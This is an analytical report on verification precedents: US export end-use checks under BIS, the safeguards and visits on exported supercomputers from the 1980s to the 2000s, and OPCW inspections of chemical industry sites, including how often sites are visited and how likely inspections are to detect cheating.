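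BIS accepted most of the recommendations but disputed some of the criticism. In reply to the May audit, it argued that comparing checks with all exports is misleading, because most exports fall outside its jurisdiction and many, such as farm products, pose little risk. The objection is fair. The 9.35 million exports include many harmless goods, so "one in 14,600" understates the chance that BIS will check a sensitive machine. Neither audit calculates that chance for controlled goods alone. But the objection doesn't explain the 23 missing visits or the delays of a year or more, which concern shipments that BIS itself had selected.

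BIS also cited its limited resources. During the period of the May audit, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, plus two US-based agents who travelled to countries the officers didn't cover. BIS sought 18 more officers in its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. When the auditors recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, BIS refused, saying that a fixed number would encourage staff to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan.

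BIS agreed with the June audit's two recommendations, closer monitoring by supervisors and regular reports to senior officials. It rejected the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of that enforcement, and blamed weaknesses on the previous administration.

### When the host government refuses

An export control officer has no right to enter a factory in another country. A visit depends on the host government, which can decline to schedule it, ignore the request or restrict it so much that it is of little use. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's commerce ministry routinely "constrained" checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

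Later the checks stopped altogether. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's top enforcement official, told a Senate committee that China had not scheduled any for over two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*. The halt is hard to see in the June audit's figures because they include Hong Kong and count checks that BIS approved, whether or not an officer carried them out.

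BIS responded on 7 October 2022 by setting deadlines after which it would move to restrict companies it couldn't check. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes two 60-day steps. If BIS couldn't complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, it would begin the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government still prevented the check 60 days after that listing, BIS would begin the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A company could therefore go from no restrictions to the harsher list in a little over four months.

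On the same day, BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities, and removed nine that it had verified.

The policy can punish a company that has done nothing wrong. Under the amended regulation, a company may pose a risk through circumstances "outside of its own control". BIS was using the companies to put pressure on their government, which had more to lose once its own manufacturers faced restrictions. The government could also no longer protect a dishonest company by doing nothing, because a missing check would now lead to a penalty.

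The early results were good for BIS. Axelrod said BIS completed more than 90 checks in China in the seven months before his testimony. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, an alert on the law firm Wiley's website, reports that BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after verifying them. According to the audit, approved verifications in China and Hong Kong also rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began just before the policy.

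Axelrod credited the policy, and the timing supports his claim, but he was defending his own agency's work. China also lifted most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, which would probably have made visits easier without the policy. BIS said that month that it was already seeing more cooperation, so it is hard to separate the effect of the policy from that of the reopening.

The same threat didn't work everywhere. LexBlog reports that the first companies BIS moved to the Entity List under the new rule were nine Russian ones, whose government had not facilitated timely checks. A penalty for refusing inspection works only if a company still wants what the inspecting government can withhold. The United States had already cut off much of its trade with Russia by then, so Russian companies had less to lose from another listing.

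According to Export Compliance Daily, the resumed visits in China let BIS verify that controlled items had gone to their intended destination. This confirms where the items are, but not how they are used.

### What the share of bad results means

BIS defended its record partly by pointing out that almost 20% of the Russia and Belarus checks had "non-favorable" results. That figure is correct (132 of 676, or 19.5%), but it combines 38 checks that found signs of a violation with 94 that officers couldn't complete. If every favorable rating was right, between 5.6% and 19.5% of the checked shipments involved violations, depending on how many of the unverified parties were innocent.

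Specialists look for the worst cases when they choose shipments to check, so even an exact violation rate for the checked shipments would be a poor estimate of the rate for all exports. Suppose buyers divert 1,000 of 100,000 sensitive shipments, or 1%. Specialists pick 500 to check, and they target well enough that 100 of these turn out to be diverted, a violation rate of 20%. Applying this rate to all 100,000 shipments would give an estimate of 20,000 diversions, twenty times the real number.

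Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Unfavorable ratings in the Russia and Belarus checks rose from 2 out of 174 in fiscal 2022 to 36 out of 502 in fiscal 2023. More buyers may have been diverting goods after the United States tightened its controls in February 2022, specialists may have become better at detecting diversion, or both.

The State Department has the same difficulty with *Blue Lantern*, its programme of end-use checks on commercial arms exports. It checks some buyers before granting a licence and others after delivery, much as BIS does. The items are usually weapons or military equipment, so an officer has less reason to ask about civilian uses and more reason to ask whether the stated buyer ordered and kept them.

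Blue Lantern also selects cases by risk. GAO says both departments keep watch lists of adverse information from earlier licence reviews and checks, and use these lists to choose new checks. A company that fails one check is therefore more likely to face another, which raises the share of unfavorable results. The two departments agreed in 2019 to share their lists, but the agreement expired in November 2022 and officials didn't notice for about two weeks. The departments continued to share the information informally.

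The two programmes' results can't easily be compared because they may choose different buyers to visit. In March 2020, responsibility for most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so the same kind of rifle passed from one set of checks to the other. If the share of unfavorable results had then fallen by half, the buyers might have been safer, or Commerce might have chosen different buyers to visit.

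To estimate the violation rate for all sensitive exports, BIS would need to check a random sample. If officers visited 300 randomly chosen shipments and found no violations, BIS could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, assuming visits always expose violations. If visits expose only half of violations, that limit rises to 2%, and if they expose a tenth, it rises to 10%. Because a visit is more likely to expose a missing machine than a misused one, a random sample could give a fairly precise estimate of how many machines have gone missing, but a much less precise one of how many are still at the declared factory and used for an undeclared purpose.

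## Checking what exported supercomputers computed

A buyer can misuse a supercomputer without moving it. The same machine can forecast the weather and run calculations for a nuclear weapon, and it looks the same while doing both. From the 1980s, US officials therefore tried to check what foreign buyers were computing. Those checks are the closest precedent for checking the use of AI chips.

### India's weather computer

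In the mid-1980s India wanted at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. US officials worried that India would use them for weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the United States had wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty, and by December 1986 Washington had reportedly dropped both demands.

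Washington also insisted on a smaller machine. India had asked for the two-processor XMP-24 from the American company Cray Research, but the agreement of October 1987 allowed only the single-processor XMP-14 (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the two models used identical processors (*Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). The limit therefore reduced how much India could compute, but probably not what kinds of calculation it could run. The weather centre in New Delhi, NCMRWF, dedicated the machine on 25 March 1989.

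The two governments kept the safeguards secret during the talks. In March 1988 the same Indian minister said only that the American conditions concerned "the security and end-use of the Super Computer", according to the Rajya Sabha's *XMP-14 Super Computer* (1988). Clark managed the British team that supported Cray's Indian customer. In his memoir, *Cray Customer Service*, he recalls that export licences often restricted which groups could use a machine and required the buyer to protect its data and premises. The Indian weather centre paid for a platoon of soldiers to guard the site.

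Cray's staff could learn a lot about how a computer was used just by doing their jobs. The company supplied each of its early machines with about 2.4 engineers and an analyst, and Clark says it kept engineers on site for the XMP too. The analyst looked after the operating system, helped users get more out of the computer, and read through a copy of its memory after a crash. An analyst could therefore learn who was using the machine, which programs they ran and sometimes what data was in them. Clark doesn't say whether the Indian licence required Cray to report any of this to Washington. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the computer stayed under "direct US security" until 1994.

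Some evidence suggests that the restrictions on users worked. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that scientists had tried to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been turned away. Cray cited the story as proof that its safeguards were adequate, according to a 1993 news report by Stuart Auerbach (reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*, 2021). But these scientists had asked openly, and nobody knows whether Cray would have noticed if a meteorologist with a valid account had run the same calculations for them.

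### What job logs can show

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a template from after April 2006, required buyers to log every program the computer ran and keep the logs for at least two years. The buyer's security staff had to approve every user, inspect programs when necessary and remove any that broke the licence terms. Remote access and upgrades needed US permission. US officials could visit at short notice, analyse the software, and compare the logs and the list of users with the licence. The bureau's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* is a completed example for a fictional company that forecasts underwater weather. Most commercial buyers, however, only had to sign a certification.

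Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who tuned weather programs for China's meteorological agency, reviewed such logs for an IBM supercomputer there. He told The Next Platform that the US government required an American citizen to do this. Entries gave each program's name and running time, among other details. Every three months he sorted the jobs by user and application and wrote a report, which IBM passed to the government. He pointed out that nobody would label a file "NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe", so the names alone proved little. He said he never found anything suspicious and was sure he would have known if there had been anything.

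His confidence has some basis. A person who tunes a forecasting program knows roughly how long it should run and who normally runs it, so he would notice a strange job sooner than a visiting official. But he worked for the company that had sold China the machine, and The Next Platform mentions no independent check of his reports.

By a rough calculation, forecasting and maintenance would have left 77% of the year on India's supercomputer for research or idle time. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, so one forecast a day would use 1,825 of the year's 8,760 hours. Maintenance would add another 208 hours, based on Clark's figure of about four hours a week for earlier Crays. A secret weapons calculation could therefore have run without displacing any forecasts, and a reviewer would have had to find it among research jobs whose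 programs and running times changed constantly.

### Sales to Russian weapons laboratories

Export rules were based on a computer's speed in *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the rules for 50 "tier 3" countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. According to a September 1999 report by GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, an exporter could send these countries a machine of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence if it determined that the buyer did only civilian work. The exporter still needed a licence to send a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a military or weapons-related buyer.

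The change also meant that computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan. US officials had turned down a Cray for a secret Israeli site because Americans could not enter it, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. After the change, they could approve the same sale even though Americans still could not enter the site.

A sale to Russia soon tested whether exporters could judge which buyers were civilian. Milhollin (1997), in *Testimony*, told a House committee that the American manufacturer Silicon Graphics had shipped four supercomputers to Chelyabinsk-70, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. According to *Testimony*, the company gave the buyer's official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, in a memo to the Commerce Department dated 15 January 1997. GAO dates the exports to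 Russian weapons laboratories to 1997, but the memo already treated this sale as complete, so the sale probably took place in 1996.

Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project and campaigned for tighter controls, took the memo as proof that Silicon Graphics knew where the computers were going. GAO describes Congress's concern more mildly, as a worry that exporters might not know what their customers did. Under either reading, an official who knew the institute's name could have stopped the sale without seeing a job log or asking what the computers were calculating.

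### A visit to every computer

Congress responded with two requirements in the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) says the changes would make the administration "verify the actual uses" of many exported computers.

First, exporters had to notify Commerce before selling computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. Commerce circulated each notice to other agencies for ten days, and the exporter needed a licence if any of them objected in writing. GAO counted 938 notices from February 1998 to March 1999. The agencies let 828 sales proceed and required licence applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of those, denied six and returned 79 without action, which blocked the exports unless the sellers applied again. Nine of the 101 involved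 buyers that had previously received such computers without a licence. Some exporters cancelled their applications and shipped machines below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

Second, Commerce had to carry out a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a tier 3 country, whether or not the sale had needed a licence. The act set no deadline. GAO reported these results for the first year, to 17 November 1998:

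| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| 15 other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China accounted for most of the gap. It refused visits to 105 computers shipped before June 1998, when it agreed to allow checks under certain conditions. Another 82 arrived later without a Chinese end-user certificate, which the agreement called for but US rules did not yet require. Commerce thought it futile to ask for visits to either group. Elsewhere, Commerce had checked 103 of 199 computers, or 52%.

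Besides the usual checks of serial numbers and upgrades, officials asked who had remote access and why, and whether the computer's use matched its stated purpose. Commerce's guidelines also told them to consider whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site, which could suggest an undeclared use. None of these steps required officials to examine the jobs the computer had already run.

All 104 completed checks were favorable. The most serious finding that GAO reported came from an unfinished check, which had found two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. That finding concerned who had the machines. GAO concluded that visits confirmed location and, where practical, use, but that "there are limitations to determining end-use". It was blunter about the visits in testimony in May 2000: "as traditionally conducted, they do not verify computer end use."

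The 104 favorable results are therefore weak evidence against misuse. Even if Commerce had chosen those computers at random, and each visit to a misused computer had a one-in-ten chance of exposing the misuse, a clean record would be consistent with buyers misusing more than a quarter of all the computers.

### Ordinary computers catch up

The speed thresholds rose because chips kept getting faster. The administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993. In July 1999 it raised the licence threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS, and announced a rise for military buyers from 2,000 to 6,500. A government statement on the change, available from the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that companies planned to sell single chips above 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000. A fast desktop computer would soon meet the definition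 of a machine that Commerce had to check in person.

The threshold for visits stayed at 2,000 MTOPS because the 1999 change did not alter that part of the act. Commerce told GAO that growing computer power and falling prices would soon make the visits impossible. GAO replied, correctly, that Commerce had no analysis showing when this would happen. Even so, the trend was clear. At 104 visits a year, Commerce would have needed about 96 years to visit 10,000 computers.

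GAO also questioned whether the earlier relaxation had been necessary. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study, which GAO found in 1998 had no evidence for its claim that such computers were uncontrollable. Another GAO report that year indicated that Tier 3 countries apparently could not yet buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction. GAO also said that, except for nuclear weapons, the administration had not worked out what speeds particular countries would need for military work. The thresholds therefore reflected the availability of computers more than the danger of their military use. A weapons calculation that was worrying on a 2,000-MTOPS machine in 1995 was no less dangerous in 1999, when many more people could run it.

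India had shown that a country could also get around the rules by building its own supercomputer from smaller machines. It agreed to buy a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but pulled out in December 1992 after a two-year dispute in Washington over safeguards. Meanwhile, it spent $10 million developing the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers that a threshold for single machines would not have caught. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy, and that India could use it in its nuclear programme without restrictions. Milhollin thought this vindicated the American policy, since the United States had at least not supplied the better machine. He had a point about quality. An engineer who had helped adapt India's weather program to the Param told Martin and Raghuram that it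 gave inexact results and unstable performance, though by then he worked for the company selling Crays.

Congress was divided over the visits. A House bill, the *Supercomputer Post-shipment Verification Act of 1999*, would have stopped exports to certain countries until Commerce caught up on the visits. By 2003, bills in both houses would have repealed the visit and notice requirements (Congressional Research Service 2003).

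### Resident reviewers and occasional visitors

Commerce's visits took fairly little staff time. It typically sent two agents abroad for two or three weeks, and they also used the trip to check prospective buyers and meet local companies. It made one such trip to India in fiscal 1998. If that team did most of the 20 Indian checks, it had less than a day for each. A visit that short could reveal a missing computer, an unreported upgrade or a military owner. To catch misuse, the agents would have had to arrive while it was happening or find traces that the buyer had failed to remove.

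A resident reviewer can follow a machine's use over months and ask about a job while its user still remembers it. This makes several kinds of cheating harder, such as lending an account to an outsider or running a long calculation every night. To detect a disguised program, the reviewer also needs to read the code and understand the science. Weather forecasting and weapons design involve different specialists, so a list of users helps show what the machine is used for. The list would be much less helpful at an AI company where the same researchers do both safety and capabilities work.

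Residents are also more intrusive, since they see the names, programs and perhaps data of everyone who uses the machine. India resisted American operators but accepted Cray's engineers, probably because it needed them to keep the computer running. Their maintenance work also covered most of the cost of keeping them there, as Christidis's tuning work did in China. That arrangement became less common as computers grew more reliable. By the end of 1993, Clark was supporting four new European customers remotely, so no resident staff could watch what they ran.

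## Inspecting chemical plants

OPCW inspectors also make short visits, but they have two advantages that the Commerce Department's agents lacked. The treaty obliges every member to let them in, and the plant has already declared what it did with each listed chemical, in tonnes. The ink maker from the earlier example shows how a visit works. It is a Schedule 2 plant that blends 20 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas.

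### One visit, from the phone call to the report

The OPCW uses an algorithm to choose which plants to inspect. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for British firms, the algorithm weighs the risk suggested by a plant's declared data, whether inspectors have visited before, and how recently. Once the OPCW picks the ink maker, it notifies the British government at least 48 hours before inspectors arrive at the plant, and officials immediately telephone the company.

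An inspection team usually has two to four members. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down meet them at the airport, check the OPCW's written instructions, and compare the team's equipment with an approved list. The escorts then have 12 hours to get the team to the plant.

The inspectors' instructions usually set three aims: to check that the site's declaration is consistent, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals (and above all makes none), and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to prohibited purposes. Only the last aim mentions purpose, and the inspectors pursue it mainly by accounting for quantities of the chemicals.

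The visit starts with a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors need it because the declaration doesn't describe how the plant makes its products. The managers explain the layout, the basis of the declared figures and any other scheduled chemicals on site. The two sides then agree on which areas the inspectors will see and in what order.

The inspectors can ask to see the blending plant, the control room, the warehouse, the waste treatment works and any disused buildings. They also typically visit the medical room and the fire station, possibly because a plant that secretly handled nerve agents would probably keep antidotes and unusual protective equipment. The inspectors never operate the machinery, but they can watch staff measure the stock.

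The inspectors then check the records for the three previous calendar years and the current year so far. For the material balance, they check the ink maker's purchases against invoices, its blending against production records, and the stock that should remain against what is in the tank. Suppose the company bought 63 tonnes of thiodiglycol over the three years and should have 4.5 tonnes left.

If the tank holds 4.4 tonnes, inspectors will probably accept the difference, because scales and flow meters are not exact. However, an error of just 1% in the purchases would be 630 kilograms, a small loss for an ink company but a worrying amount of mustard gas precursor. Measurement error can hide more at larger plants. At a site that handles 5,000 tonnes, 1% is 50 tonnes.

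A visit also makes it harder to overstate ink output, which the declaration form does little to prevent. To hide 10 missing tonnes of thiodiglycol, the company would have to claim it had made 100 tonnes of ink that didn't exist. The UK government tells Schedule 2 plants to have records ready on raw materials, product dispatches, waste and maintenance shutdowns. The company would therefore also need false papers for 90 tonnes of other ingredients, and its shutdown records would have to leave enough running time to blend them. A well-organised government could probably still fake all of this.

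The team can spend up to 96 hours on the inspection and another 24 writing its preliminary findings. The company and its escorts read the draft and can suggest corrections and point out commercial secrets. Before the team leaves, British officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the plant's consent. The team leader's supervisors in The Hague review the findings, and the OPCW usually issues the final report within two weeks.

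### Lighter checks at other plants

The other inspectable plants outside Schedule 1 get more notice and a shorter visit:

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other chemical production facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum time for inspection | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Past years checked | Three | One | One |
| Check on quantities | Full material balance | Full material balance | Total production |
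| Main aims | Accurate declaration, no Schedule 1 production, no diversion | Same as Schedule 2 | Accurate declaration, no Schedule 1 production |

At a Schedule 1 facility the inspectors can arrive in the country on 24 hours' notice, and their visit has no time limit.

Five days' notice gives a dishonest manager time to move drums and wash out pipes, but probably not to remove a ventilation system built for extremely toxic chemicals. A visit to one of the other plants therefore gives better evidence of what the plant is equipped to make than of what it made last month. These plants also declare no scheduled chemicals that inspectors could trace, so the team spends much of its day checking that the declared total output is right and that nothing on the site looks like Schedule 1 production.

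When everything is in order, the inspectors can report that the declaration matches the records and that they found no Schedule 1 production. They can't tell what the managers intend, so an insecticide maker that planned to switch to nerve agents next year, but had done nothing yet, would pass the inspection.

### Tests that reveal only listed chemicals

Sampling could help detect unrecorded activity, but the OPCW rarely does it. According to the OPCW (2025), its inspectors took and analysed samples in six of their 200 industry inspections in 2024. They did so in 11 inspections in 2015 and in none in 2021 or 2022.

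Plant staff take the sample while inspectors and government escorts watch. The team normally analyses it at or near the plant, which requires two more inspectors and about 20 square metres of laboratory space.

Companies have good reason to dislike sampling, because a sample from a reactor can reveal a secret ingredient or an impurity that tells a competitor how the process works. The OPCW therefore limits what its instrument shows. The instrument separates the sample into its components and breaks each one into fragments. The masses of the fragments form a pattern, which software compares with a library of known patterns. In its restricted mode, the software displays only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty. Inspectors can then learn that a sample contains thiodiglycol and no mustard without learning the recipe for the ink.

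Both sides have some protection against cheating. The inspectors bring their own equipment, so the company can't rig it, and the host government checks that it is the approved model. But the restricted mode recognizes only chemicals whose patterns are in its library. If chemists invent a nerve agent that isn't in it, the screen will show nothing, just as it would for a harmless solvent. Protecting the company's secrets therefore makes inspectors less able to notice chemicals they didn't expect.

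Inspectors can also detect a chemical without learning why it was there. In November 2018, they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian government research centre in Barzah, where they had a right to enter every room. The OPCW raised the finding with the Syrian government again in November 2024 but received no new technical information that would settle the matter, and it still had no satisfactory explanation for the chemical.

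### Managed access, and the American limits

Restricted software is one form of *managed access*, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors answer their question. The UK government lists several simpler forms. A company can clear unrelated papers from an office, cover sensitive equipment, log off computers unrelated to the inspection, or allow only one or two inspectors into a room. The inspection plan also sets out an agreed route around the site.

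At the ink factory, the managers might cover a screen that shows a pigment recipe but leave the thiodiglycol meter visible. If they cover the meter too, they have to show some other way how much thiodiglycol the plant used, because managed access doesn't release a company from proving that it complies. The UK government warns firms to use these measures sparingly, since routinely covering things up makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

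One method, *random selective access*, lets the inspectors choose a random sample of documents or buildings to inspect. Suppose the ink maker has falsified 20 of its 200 batch records. If the inspectors pick ten at random, they have a 66% chance of getting at least one false record, and if they pick 20, the chance is 89%. The company can black out customers' names in the chosen records without affecting these odds. The method fails if the company chooses the sample, or if the false records look just like the real ones.

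The United States set firmer limits when it wrote the treaty into its own law. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, no sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The president can also refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If a plant's owner doesn't consent to an inspection, the government needs a warrant.

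British practice is more open than American practice. The UK government says members "cannot refuse" sampling or an inspection, and it allows samples to go to laboratories chosen by the OPCW if no other arrangement works. The American rule that samples must stay in the country matters most when a result is in dispute, because countries that already distrust the United States would have to accept an analysis done there. Other members could also cite the American law to justify similar limits. The rule does keep American firms' trade secrets out of foreign laboratories, but the restricted software used for analysis at the plant already gives them much of that protection.

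### The chance of a visit

At the end of 2024, the OPCW could inspect 5,072 industrial sites in 80 countries. It carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and recovered to 200 in 2024. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 2025, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

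In March, the Director-General warned that travel costs, security problems and restrictions in several countries could prevent the OPCW from meeting its 2026 inspection target. By then it had done 45 of the year's inspections, slightly ahead of schedule.

If the OPCW inspects *n* out of *N* sites each year and picks them at random, the chance that it visits a particular site at least once in *y* years is

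1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*y*

The fraction *n*/*N* is a site's chance of a visit in one year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of being missed that year, and raising the result to the power *y* gives the chance of being missed in all *y* years. The table applies the formula to the 2025 inspections and the site counts from the end of 2024.

| Type of site | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2025 | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 5 years | Chance in 10 years |
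|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 92% | 99% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 21% | 70% | 91% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 13% | 24% |
| Other | 4,441 | 130 | 2.9% | 14% | 26% |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% | 18% | 33% |

The overall figure of 3.9% is misleading because hardly any site faces that chance. The ink maker can expect a visit within a few years, while an ordinary organic chemicals plant will probably go more than 20 years without one. Going back to 241 inspections would help only a little. Even if all 41 extra visits went to the plants in the "other" row, their chance of being inspected within ten years would rise only from 26% to 32%.

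The real selection is only partly random, because the OPCW takes earlier visits into account. A plant that inspectors have never seen is more likely to be chosen than the formula suggests, and one they saw recently is less likely. If the OPCW took the 4,441 other plants in turn, it would reach all of them in 34 years, whereas random selection would miss about a third over the same period. But some randomness is worth having, because under a strict rota each manager would know, as soon as the inspectors left, that they wouldn't be back for decades.

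A plant's chance of inspection also depends on which country it is in. For Schedule 3 and other plants together, the treaty's verification annex limits each member to three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. In 2015, Britain had 97 declarations in these categories, which allowed seven inspections. Figures from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero show that it received all seven, or about 7%. A country with 1,000 such sites can receive only 20 inspections a year, or 2%. Over ten years, a plant there has at most an 18% chance of a visit under random selection. The cap stops countries with large industries from taking up most of the inspectors' time, but it also makes it easier to hide a plant in those countries.

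Deterrence is therefore weakest in the largest category. If a visit has a 50% chance of exposing a plant that is cheating, an owner who cheats in this category faces a 1.5% chance of exposure each year. That deters only owners who would lose at least about 68 times what a year of cheating brings in if they were exposed. A government might well lose that much if inspectors found it making nerve agents.

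More frequent visits would take much more inspector time. In 2024 the OPCW spent 755 inspector-days on 42 Schedule 2 inspections, or about 18 per visit. Visits to the other plants averaged about eight. Visiting all 4,441 of them every year would take roughly 37,000 inspector-days, nearly 17 times what the OPCW used for all its industry inspections that year.

### What the inspectors find

Mostly they find mistakes in paperwork. The OPCW sorts discrepancies into three groups, and its 200 inspections in 2024 produced these results:

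- *Further information needed* (108 inspections). The declaration had a minor error, such as the wrong owner, address, product code or number of plants. The company usually corrects it in its next declaration.
- *Issue requiring further attention* (11 inspections). These are more serious. The UK government's examples include a plant that should have been in the declaration, a scheduled chemical that the site failed to declare, and figures that were badly wrong.
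- *Uncertainty* (none). The inspectors record this when poor records prevent a material balance, or when they couldn't see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 production.

On three other occasions, inspectors travelled to a plant because of an error in its declaration and found that it wasn't open to inspection. Even small errors can matter, since the OPCW uses declared data to choose which plants to inspect. A plant that enters the wrong product code, for example, may look safer than it is.

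The lack of any uncertainties contrasts with the US checks on exports to Russia and Belarus, 14% of which officers failed to complete. The OPCW has a right of access, and its host governments can punish plants that obstruct it. In Britain, a company that fails to keep adequate records or blocks the inspectors can face prosecution. An uncertainty also gives every other member reason to suspect that the inspected country is breaking the treaty, so everyone at the plant has a strong reason to resolve the problem before the team leaves. This encourages companies to find missing invoices, but it might also make inspectors reluctant to record a doubt. The lack of uncertainties doesn't show which effect is larger.

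The material balance works much less well between countries. Members reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in 2023 that were large enough to declare. Of these, 567 (70%) had discrepancies. Many probably have innocent causes, such as a cargo that left in December and arrived in January, or two governments that treat mixtures differently. But with so many discrepancies, a real diversion would be easy to overlook.

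Some declarations also arrive late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 72 members filed their figures for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026. For 2024, 76 had filed on time and 101 had filed by a year later. Kuwait, which has Schedule 2 sites to report, submitted its 2024 declaration 364 days late.

Many governments may lack the legal power to do better. Of the treaty's 193 members, 131 have reported passing all the basic laws it requires, according to the OPCW (2026). Another 36 have only some of them, and the remaining 26 have reported none or not answered. A government that can't compel companies to report their chemicals will have trouble telling the OPCW which plants exist.

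### No weapons programme exposed

No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. Supporters of the system believe the inspections deter governments from misusing declared plants, so they expect a successful system to find nothing. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* calls industry verification "a cornerstone of the Convention" and credits it with ensuring compliance.

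Weak inspections could also find nothing. Suppose one of the 4,441 other plants had been making weapons for 25 years, inspections had continued at the 2025 rate, and each visit to that plant had an even chance of exposing it. The inspectors would have had only a 31% chance of catching it. If ten plants had been making weapons, they would have had a 97% chance of catching at least one.

The clean record is therefore decent evidence against widespread cheating at declared plants, but poor evidence against a single programme. If each visit had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing cheating, the inspectors would have had a 52% chance of catching any of the ten.

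A government with a secret programme has little reason to run it at a declared plant. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons. The OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but the declaration was incomplete. Under pressure from a special OPCW team, Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six chemical agents. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW gained access to former weapons scientists and tens of thousands of pages of documents. It now thinks more than 100 places may have been involved in the programme, and by March 2026 it had visited 20 of them. Routine industry inspections played no reported part in these discoveries.

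Evidence can disappear even after insiders report it. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new government to keep them in place, but both sides postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The government is investigating, and the explanation may be innocent, but the inspectors can no longer examine the cylinders intact.

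### Challenge inspections

The treaty lets any member request a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory, even an undeclared one. The inspected country gets 12 hours' notice, and a larger team can then work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

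A country that gets 12 hours' notice can still have five days before inspectors enter, the same as for a routine visit to a Schedule 3 plant. Under the verification annex, it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before it must let them inside the area they asked to see. The inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site during the wait, so removing a large piece of equipment would be risky, but staff could still clean the pipes. Once inside, the inspectors have to negotiate how much they see under managed access.

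No member has ever used the procedure, according to the UK government's guide, although Britain and others have held practice inspections. The OPCW received no requests in 2024. Members with suspicions have chosen milder steps, such as the treaty's clarification procedure, which obliges a government to answer questions but doesn't send inspectors. In 2025, Mauritania, Chad and Benin used it to question Sudan about its alleged use of chemical weapons. In March 2026, five European countries used it to question Russia, after concluding that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from a frog toxin called epibatidine. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that the Council forwarded their questions to Russia and kept the matter on its agenda.

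These cases partly explain the preference. A country requesting a challenge inspection must name a site, and the Europeans had evidence from samples taken from a dead man's body but none about a particular laboratory. A country that knows the site may have learned of it from a spy or an intercepted message, and requesting an inspection could reveal the source. The accused government might also respond by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's military sites.

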